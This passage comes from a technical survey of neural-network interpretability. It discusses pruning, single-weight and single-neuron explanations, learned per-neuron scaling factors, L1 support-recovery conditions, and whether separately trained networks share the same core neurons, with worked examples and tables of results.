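Next, they pruned only the later layers. Each neuron in the first hidden layer has one weight per pixel, so its 784 weights can be drawn as one picture, with colours for positive and negative values. The network kept about 95% of its weights and reached 93.5% accuracy. Its last two layers were several times smaller than in the first version, and the rest of the computation for each digit fitted clearly into one diagram. They could see, for example, that ink in the middle of the image counted against the digit 0. The output for the digit 2 was constant, so the network predicted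 2 when all the other digits' scores were low enough. However, it was harder than before to tell what each first-layer neuron detected.

The version with far more weights was easier to read because people could take in most of them at a glance. A scaling factor on each first-layer neuron would suit this kind of diagram, since removing a neuron removes a whole picture. Convolutional networks are harder to draw because they apply each filter at many positions. The researchers pruned one to 187 weights and 80% accuracy, but the graph for a single digit still had 1,659 vertices.

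Separating a network's weights into clear groups may not make its decisions simpler. In the vision transformers of *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruning produced groups of neurons with stronger connections within each group and weaker ones between groups, but the circuits for different classes shared as many components as before. Fine-tuning the pruned models to recover accuracy changed the measures of individual neurons as much as pruning did, so a fair comparison needs an unpruned network that has had the same extra training.

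### Explaining single weights

Gao and colleagues trained networks with few weights from the start and obtained much smaller circuits than ordinary training produces. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined whether a person could also understand the individual weights that remain, across all kinds of text, not just on one task.

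They set one weight to zero and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and proposes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a quotation mark". To test a rule, they run the model with the weight active only where the rule applies, then with the weight active only where it doesn't. If L₀ is the original loss and L₁ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, the measure for each run is

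share of the damage repaired = 1 − (loss in that run − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

A good rule repairs most of the damage where it applies and little elsewhere. A rule's score is the smaller of two numbers: the share of damage repaired where the rule applies, and 1 minus the share repaired elsewhere.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, undoing 90% of the increase. Restoring it only everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.008, undoing 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, which passes the required 0.75. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half of all positions, since otherwise a rule that always applies could pass.

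The table gives the percentage of sampled non-zero feed-forward weights that passed. The last column is the strictest, because a weight's average score has to be reliably above the threshold over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
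| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same text. Code is more regular than general text, which could explain part of the gap between the first and last rows. About a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models passed the strict test, while the dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large. In a dense model, many weights probably contribute to each computation, so we learn little by examining one weight alone.

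These results support selecting whole neurons, rather than single weights, in an ordinary dense network. Explaining a network by its single weights is reasonable when training has limited the number of non-zero weights, though even in the best of these models 85% of those weights failed the strict test. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not everything it does.

### Neurons in large language models

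Because of superposition, many researchers stopped using neurons as their unit of analysis and turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent a layer's activity as a few active features from a much longer list. Several studies from 2026 suggest that they abandoned neurons too early.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched for the neurons that make Llama-3.1-8B choose a singular or plural verb, as in "The parents are". Earlier comparisons had used the output of each feed-forward block, after the outgoing weights have mixed its neurons together. Measuring each neuron before this mixing gave circuits about 100 times smaller. With an improved gradient score, about 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. A circuit of about 200 neurons almost fully preserved the behaviour when everything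 else was held at its average, and ablating that circuit almost fully removed the behaviour. This made neurons about as efficient as sparse autoencoder features.

These totals count the same neuron separately at each word position, so the number of different neurons may be lower. The attention heads also kept working during the test, so the 200 neurons aren't the whole mechanism. Each scaling factor is better placed on the neuron's own activity, before the outgoing weights. The activation function acts on each neuron separately there, which Arora and colleagues think is why the individual numbers are more meaningful at that point.

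A small circuit can still consist of neurons that can't be interpreted. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons are interpretable and that researchers mistook broad concepts for arbitrary mixtures. For example, a well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata reinterprets it as a detector of V-shaped contours, which also responds to foxes and V-shaped flames. Changing the same classifier's architecture, but not its size or training data, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to at least 99%.

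Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. One scaling factor multiplies both poles, so selection keeps or removes them together. For example, a neuron could help with commas when positive and with names when negative. Each pole would have one main job, but removing the neuron would remove both. A search could instead give each pole its own factor.

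Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how much weak activity is included and what counts as one job. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose. Nanda also worries that explaining part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete understanding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For example, a core could contain 50 plausibly labelled neurons and still depend on a combination that none of the labels describes.

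Cammarata found that versions of the image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly readable, but neurons in the smaller ones responded to broader concepts. One neuron might respond to cars in general, where a larger network has separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If this holds for cores, joint training would tend to leave broad neurons, while freezing the weights would leave a selection of the large network's narrower ones. Broad neurons would be less troubling than neurons that each respond to several unrelated concepts, as expected under superposition.

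In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested readability more directly by having AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random passages. Most neurons had one dominant role, though some were polysemantic. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the loss by only 2.9%. The strong neurons differ between runs, so a fixed 7.8% of the neurons would not necessarily be enough.

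### What a neuron contributes

A neuron can fire on inputs that look incoherent when listed together and still have the same simple effect on the output each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes a neuron that makes the word "John" more likely both in questions about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in questions about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

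This is encouraging for learned factors, because a feed-forward neuron's contribution is its activity multiplied by a fixed list of outgoing weights, and the factor scales exactly that contribution. But a factor trained only on questions about passwords would show that the neuron is needed for that task without showing that it is also used for questions about the Bible. To identify the neuron's role correctly, a reader has to look at its outgoing weights and at its behavior on text outside the task.

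Facts are a harder case because, as Shone and Dunlap find, making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. Neurons can therefore be the right unit of analysis even when no small subnetwork exists. A strong penalty might still produce a short list of neurons by keeping only one of several routes to the answer, and the reader would miss the others.

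### Choosing a score for the question

A neuron's learned scaling factor and the gradient with respect to that factor both help a reader decide which neurons to study, but neither shows what a neuron means. A factor of 0.95, for example, shows that the search kept the neuron. To label it, a researcher has to examine what activates it and what it adds to the output.

Tracing how the chosen neurons work together also requires a score for each connection. Weight size is a reasonable first filter when the neurons in a layer are similarly active, but removing each connection and measuring the loss is more reliable. Removing neurons and pruning connections also combine well. In the two-layer example, learned factors could first reduce the 200 neurons to 20, and pruning could then remove 80 of the 100 connections among them, leaving each receiving neuron with an average of two inputs.

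No published study seems to have compared how well people understand a core found with learned factors and one found by weight size. The closest experiment concerns only the final layer of an image classifier, and it tests whether people can name a feature rather than whether they can understand how a core works. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), annotators saw six images from two classes that relied on the same feature, in a ResNet-50 with either its ordinary final layer or a sparse one. Five annotators per set judged whether the images shared a pattern, rated their confidence, described the pattern, and said whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings.

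A direct comparison would take both cores from the same frozen network, with equal losses and the same number of neurons in each layer. After studying one core, participants would predict how the full network responds to new inputs and what happens when particular neurons are ablated. The accuracy of their predictions would measure understanding better than their confidence would, because a short list of neurons with plausible labels can seem clear even when it is wrong.

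## Whether a second search finds the same core

Suppose a search finds that 40 of a network's 1,000 neurons are enough for a task. A researcher might then ask whether another search would find the same 40, whether a separately trained network contains a matching 40, and whether these neurons perform the task the way the full network does. A yes to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a yes to the others. A search could return the same neurons every time because it has the same error each time, and a core found in only one network could still perform the task the way that network does.

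### Repeated searches on one network

In the simplest case, repeated searches are certain to find the same core. If a network has one hidden layer, a linear output and frozen weights, its output is a sum of the neurons' contributions, each multiplied by its factor. The squared error plus an L1 penalty is then a convex function of the factors, so it has no local minimum above its lowest point. Only one set of factors reaches that point, unless some neuron's contribution equals a weighted sum of the others' on every input. The four-neuron exclusive-or network has no such neuron, so every search on it with the same λ removes the same neurons, wherever the factors start, provided the search runs until they stop changing.

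In other networks, several sets of neurons can tie. This one also computes exclusive or:

½·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ½·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½·ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The first two neurons supply half the answer and the last two supply the other half. Either pair can supply all of it if its factors rise to 2 and the other pair's fall to 0. The L1 sum is then 4, the same as with all four factors at 1, so the penalty is the same and the result depends on where the factors start. Duplicate neurons cause the same kind of tie, but no two neurons here are alike.

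The guarantee also fails if the network is deeper, if the method uses random gates or a penalty with a power below 1, or if training updates the weights along with the scaling factors. In each case, the problem is no longer convex.

Méloux and colleagues measured how common alternatives are by enumerating them. The exclusive-or network had 85 working circuits, and another of the same shape had 59. They also trained a larger network to tell the handwritten digits 0 and 1 apart, and found 3,209 valid circuits in just its last few layers, which have three neurons each.

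These counts overstate the problem for a search over neurons, because two circuits can use the same neurons and differ only in their connections. Two hidden layers of three neurons allow 49 sets with at least one neuron in each layer, so many of the 85 circuits must use the same set as another circuit. In the digit network, the 3,209 circuits use at most 343 sets, an average of more than nine circuits per set. Some circuits may also be larger versions of others, with an unnecessary part added.

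Still, some of the ambiguity concerns the neurons themselves. In the network with 59 circuits, the signal "at least one input is 1" matched either of two first-layer neurons perfectly. Choosing the sparsest circuit didn't resolve the ambiguity in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

The overlap between repeated searches needs a baseline. Two random sets of 50 neurons from a layer of 200 share 12.5 on average (50 × 50 / 200), so sharing 15 is close to chance and sharing 45 is strong agreement. The neurons that appear in every result may not form a core. If one search keeps neurons 1, 2 and 3 and another keeps 1, 2 and 4, neurons 1 and 2 may not work alone. Replacing neuron 3 with neuron 4 and measuring the loss is more informative. If the loss stays within the tolerance, the searches differ only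 in which of two interchangeable neurons they keep.

### When the penalty finds the right neurons

*Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) gives conditions under which an L1 penalty keeps exactly the necessary elements, which statisticians call support recovery. The elements in that paper are single weights, and the analysis uses a linear approximation of the network. A frozen network with one hidden layer and a linear output is already linear in its scaling factors, so the same conditions apply to its neurons.

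Take three neurons whose contributions each have a mean square of 1. The target is the sum of the first two contributions, multiplied by their true factors, plus some noise. These two are uncorrelated with each other. The third neuron is unnecessary, but its contribution has a correlation of c with each of the others. Let τ be the largest correlation between the noise and any contribution, measured as an average product, and let b be the smaller of the two true factors, both positive. With half the mean squared error as the loss, the L1 penalty keeps the first two neurons and removes the third if

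2c < 1, (1 + 2c)τ ≤ (1 − 2c)λ, and τ + λ < b/2

With c = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the noise term τ can be at most about 0.043. If τ is 0.04, both true factors must be above 0.28. The penalty must therefore be strong enough to suppress noise but weak enough to keep the less important of the two necessary neurons.

The condition on c matters most, because changing λ can't repair a violation. Suppose c = 0.6. Raising the third neuron's factor from 0 to t lets the other two factors fall by 0.6t each, so the L1 sum drops by 1.2t − t = 0.2t. The extra error grows only with t², so for small t the penalty falls by more than the error rises. The search keeps the unnecessary neuron because that neuron can partly replace two others at once. Neurons in the same layer are often highly correlated, so real networks may well violate this condition.

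For penalties with a power below 1, Shi and colleagues prove only that the correct set is a local minimum under an additional condition, and gradient descent may not reach it. Their theorem applies only to the linear approximation, not to the training of a nonlinear network.

*Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) trains a deep network with a matrix B between the input and the rest of the network. Each row of B defines one weighted sum of the inputs, called a representation, and each column belongs to one input variable. Penalties push whole rows and columns to zero, and a further L1 penalty acts on the other weights. The paper proves that, as the amount of data grows, the probability of finding the correct numbers of representations, input variables and non-zero weights approaches 1.

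The penalty has to lie within a range that depends on how closely the network can approximate the target. The weakest necessary element also has to exceed a threshold, which rises with the strength of the penalty and the number of parameters in the smallest adequate network. The theorem guarantees only the number of representations and non-zero weights. Two searches could both end with three representations and 500 non-zero weights but use different weights, so a particular neuron may not appear in both results.

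### The argument for a shared skeleton

Udell, Park and NickyP argue in *Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge* (2022) that separately trained networks should contain the same core. They treat every possible setting of a network's weights as a point on a map, with the loss as its height. Some researchers conjecture that in overparameterised networks, all the best settings belong to one connected region of equal height, called the Rashomon ridge, though others dispute this.

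If the conjecture is right, one good network can turn into any other through small changes that never raise the loss. Udell and colleagues argue that such changes can't replace the network's internal machinery, because a half-finished replacement would raise the loss. All the networks on the ridge would then share the same essential weights and neurons, which they call the skeleton, and finding the sparsest of these networks would reveal it.

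They tested this in a research sprint of a week and a half. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, continued training with an L1 penalty on all the weights, and deleted the weights below 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05. Accuracy barely fell. They then gave both networks handwritten digits from MNIST, which neither had seen in training, and measured the cosine similarity between their outputs, which is 1 when the outputs are proportional. If both networks had been reduced to the same core, their outputs should have become nearly identical, even on unfamiliar pictures.

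The networks showed no sign of converging as pruning became heavier, and the similarity between them was generally above 0.6. Udell and colleagues conclude that either the ridge is harder to move along than they assumed or the networks on it don't share the same mechanisms.

The test compared outputs, so the order of the neurons didn't matter, but a similarity of 0.6 is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the outputs were probabilities, two unrelated networks that both spread their guesses evenly over the ten classes would score close to 1. The experiment also penalised and pruned individual weights, which kept training under the penalty before the pruning, so it doesn't directly test cores found by learning one factor per neuron. It still gives some reason not to expect two networks to converge merely because both are sparse.

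Charlie Steiner raised a more basic objection in a comment on the post. A network with many unused neurons could turn them into an entirely different working model without affecting the loss, since nothing yet depends on them. It could then gradually switch the new model on and the old one off. Exclusive or gives an exact example:

(1 − t)·[ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)] + t·[ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)]

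Both brackets equal the correct answer on all four inputs, so the output is correct for every t from 0 to 1. Only the first pair of neurons is active at t = 0, and only the second pair is active at t = 1. These two solutions share no active neurons, yet small steps in t lead from one to the other without the loss ever rising.

In a footnote, Udell and colleagues had considered networks with two skeletons. They argued that an optimal network wouldn't have a spare skeleton, because that machinery could lower its loss further. In this example the loss is already zero, so the spare machinery couldn't lower it. Steiner accepted that ordinary training would rarely produce the intermediate networks, but pointed out that the ridge includes them. Peter S. Park, replying alone, agreed that such a change was possible, even if rare.

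Spare neurons may also connect the ridge. Swapping the roles of two neurons gives an equally good network, but without spare neurons there may be no path between the two versions that keeps performance constant. A spare neuron can provide one by temporarily taking over one of the roles. More spare capacity therefore makes a connected ridge more plausible, but also gives less reason to think that the mechanism stays the same along it.

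### Wider networks keep larger cores

If a task determined its own core, widening the network would add only dispensable parts. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* by training image classifiers of different widths. They repeatedly removed the smallest 2% of the weights in each layer, without retraining, until accuracy on held-out images had fallen by 5%, and called the remaining weights the core.

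The table gives these weights as a share of the total. The rows marked "fixed core" show the share that would remain if every network kept as many weights as the standard-width network. The fully connected network is the only one Schoots and colleagues trained at five times the standard width, because the others were too large for their hardware.

| Network | Half width | Standard | Double | Five times |
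|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, measured | 50.7% | 43.3% | 39.0% | 32.2% |
| Fully connected, fixed core | 91.0% | 43.3% | 19.5% | 6.0% |
| Convolutional (Adam optimiser), measured | 54.0% | 43.0% | 36.4% | – |
| Convolutional (Adam optimiser), fixed core | 100% | 43.0% | 11.0% | – |
| Residual, measured | 53.1% | 53.1% | 54.4% | – |
| Residual, fixed core | 98.6% | 53.1% | 26.4% | – |

The share of weights kept hardly changes with width in the residual networks. In the other two types, it falls as the network widens, but far more slowly than it would if the core had a fixed size. After pruning, the standard fully connected network has about 115,000 weights and the widest has about 622,000, more than the double-width network has before pruning.

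A wide network can represent every solution that a narrow one can, since its extra weights could be set to zero, but training evidently doesn't produce those solutions. The size of a core therefore depends on the trained network as well as the task. If a search keeps 300 neurons, the task may still need fewer.

Schoots and colleagues acknowledge that removing the smallest weights is unlikely to find the smallest working subnetwork, so these figures are upper limits. A better search might keep a smaller share of the wide networks. Casper and colleagues ablated random neurons and found that the dispensable part grew faster than the width. The two results are compatible, because the necessary share can fall while the number of necessary neurons or weights still rises.

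It isn't clear why wide networks use so many weights. One possible explanation is that weights that start small stay small, so networks of every width end up with a similar share of removable weights. In the convolutional networks, roughly 59% of the smallest first-layer weights had also been among the smallest before training, compared with the 16% expected by chance. In the standard fully connected network, the figure was only 7%, which is evidence against this explanation there. Schoots and colleagues also suggest that wider networks may represent separate concepts in separate neurons instead of mixing them, but they leave this open.

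### Recovering a network of known size

The evidence for a recoverable set of neurons is better when the original network is known. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) train "student" networks to reproduce the outputs of a narrower "teacher" network. A student that does this exactly must represent every teacher neuron at least once. If a teacher neuron has an outgoing weight of 3, for example, the student might contain two copies that share its incoming weights but have outgoing weights of 1 and 2. The student can also contain neurons that cancel out, such as two whose incoming weights match and whose outgoing weights are 5 and −5.

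The method collects the incoming weights of all neurons from several students and groups nearly identical ones. Groups that recur across the students probably correspond to teacher neurons, while the unnecessary neurons differ from student to student. The method then merges each recurring group into one neuron and fine-tunes the resulting network. It recovers the teacher's neurons up to their order and, depending on the activation function, their sign or scale.

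Martinelli and colleagues built 150 small teacher networks for difficult problems and recovered 118 of them using student networks four times as wide. Of the recovered networks, 111 had exactly the right number of neurons, and the other seven had at most four too many. Starting with spare neurons was important. For one teacher with four neurons, none of 20 students with four neurons learned the function exactly, but the method succeeded with wider students.

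It also worked fairly well on teachers with one hidden layer trained on images, although the neuron counts were less reliable. For a ReLU teacher with 64 neurons trained on CIFAR-10, the reconstruction had almost twice as many neurons.

This is compatible with the many circuits that Méloux and colleagues found, because the two studies set different requirements. The students have to match the teacher's numerical outputs almost exactly, while a circuit that computes XOR only has to give the right answer. Expand-and-Cluster recovered a digit classifier with 256 hidden neurons almost neuron for neuron, though the task could probably be done with fewer. Reproducing a function exactly can determine which neurons are needed, but every search for a small core allows some tolerance, so different cores can qualify.

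A scaling factor can sometimes merge duplicate neurons as well. Suppose two copies have outgoing weights of 1 and 2. With both factors at 1, the L1 penalty is 2. Setting the first copy's factor to 0 and the second's to 1.5 gives the same combined output and lowers the penalty to 1.5. A gate that can't rise above 1 can't merge them this way.

Martinelli and colleagues also tested a related pruning method, OTOv2, which penalises whole neurons and pushes them to exactly zero. They ran it ten times, with different settings, on students four times as wide as a 128-neuron teacher. No run both matched the teacher closely and kept the right number of neurons. They suspect that gradually shrinking the network makes training more likely to get stuck. OTOv2 penalises groups of weights while those weights are still training, so its failure is only indirect evidence about scaling factors learned on a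 frozen network.

Kruschke and Movellan's experiment with trainable gains is closer to a direct test, because three neurons were known to be enough. Their strongest penalty usually left exactly three, but this checks only how many neurons remain, not which ones. A stricter test could start with a small teacher network, add duplicate neurons and neurons that cancel each other out, and freeze all the weights. Researchers could then train the scaling factors from several starting points and check whether each search leaves one copy of every original neuron and nothing else.

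### Neurons that recur across models

Large models don't come with a known teacher, but researchers can check whether similar neurons appear in separately trained models. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) call these Rosetta Neurons in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They run the same text or images through two models and correlate the activity of every neuron in one with that of every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each is the other's closest counterpart.

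They compared several families of language models, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and vision models with up to 5 billion. The number of matches followed a power law:

number of matches = k · (number of neurons)^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matching share falls to 40% of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend, so the pattern isn't just a result of having more neurons to choose from.

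Dravid and colleagues explain this in terms of superposition. A very useful concept gets its own neuron, and these concepts tend to be the same across separately trained models. Less useful concepts share neurons, and each model can mix them differently. Consistent with this, the matching neurons were more selective in larger models, while the others remained less selective.

Cores from two large models may therefore share some neurons, especially for frequent and important concepts, without matching as a whole. The comparison doesn't show that the matching neurons belong to any core. It requires no minimum correlation for a match, and two neurons that are active on the same inputs could still affect their models differently because their outgoing weights differ. To test whether the cores overlap, researchers could search both models for the same task and compare the number of surviving neurons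 that match with the number that match in random sets from the same layers.

A network's general organisation may be more repeatable than its individual parts. Shi and colleagues trained 30 networks with an L1 penalty to calculate five arithmetic functions at once. Across these networks, weights in the early layers tended to serve more functions than weights in later layers. Two networks can share this pattern even if none of their individual weights correspond.

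### Whether the core works like the full network

Even if every search returns the same neurons, those neurons may not perform the task the way the full network does. Khakzar and colleagues showed that a core can use neurons that are inactive in the intact network, and a search could make this error every time. Tests of sufficiency and necessity measure the core's effect on the output, but they may not determine how its neurons produce that output.

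Méloux and colleagues looked at this by assigning logic gates, such as AND and OR, to the neurons in each circuit. An assignment counted as valid if it was consistent with the neurons' activity. The 85 exclusive-or circuits averaged 535.8 valid assignments each. In a broader set of networks, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median total per network from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once, up to four, reduced this total.

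Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps. The totals make some of the resulting explanations look more different than they are. In one network, a neuron represents "both inputs are 1" in one algorithm and the opposite in another, which only swaps the labels for high and low activity. Other explanations place the same step in different neurons, which matters more to someone who wants to intervene on that step. The researchers suggest that several valid explanations may be acceptable for predicting or controlling the network. For people who want a single explanation, they propose stricter criteria, including a causal reason for each part left out.

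Two pruned networks with similar accuracy on a task can differ in how faithfully they represent the original network, and inputs from outside the task can reveal the difference. Udell and colleagues found that deleting weights up to 0.05 didn't significantly reduce CIFAR-10 accuracy, but higher thresholds changed the outputs on handwritten digits more. Training longer with the L1 penalty gave smaller networks that still behaved much like their unpruned originals on the digits.

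A simple computation can also be hard to recognize because the core lists too many neurons. Kruschke (1989) describes how this happens in *Distributed bottlenecks for improved generalization in back-propagation networks*. Suppose a layer of N neurons receives its input from M neurons. Each of the N neurons has a list of incoming weights, and the rank R of the weight matrix is the number of these lists that are linearly independent. If R is smaller than M, the layer is a bottleneck, because only R independent combinations of the M outputs can affect it. The bottleneck is local if N equals R and distributed if N is larger than R.

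For example, 100 ReLU neurons could all receive the same weighted sum x of the previous layer's outputs, where x lies between 0 and 1. Their biases differ, so they become active at x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. With suitable outgoing weights, their sum approximates x² to within 0.000025. This is a distributed bottleneck with N = 100 and R = 1.

If the user accepts an error of 0.0001, a search can remove every second neuron and double the factors of the rest. A more efficient selection would still need dozens of neurons, because each one bends the line at only one point. The search would return a core of perhaps 50 neurons, although the layer only squares one number. Labelling the neurons separately would give 50 descriptions of the form "active when x is above 0.38". Calculating the rank of the surviving neurons' incoming weights would show that they all depend on the same quantity.

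Spreading a computation over many neurons also makes it less sensitive to noise and damage, which is why Kruschke preferred distributed bottlenecks to removing neurons. Suppose the next layer averages 100 neurons that carry the same signal, each with an independent random error of about 0.1. The average then has an error of about 0.01. A core that keeps one of these neurons, with a scaling factor of 100, gives the same output when there is no noise, but noise gives it an error of about 0.1, ten times as large. Adding a little noise to the neurons' outputs in both the core and the full network would reveal this difference, even if their predictions match on clean data.
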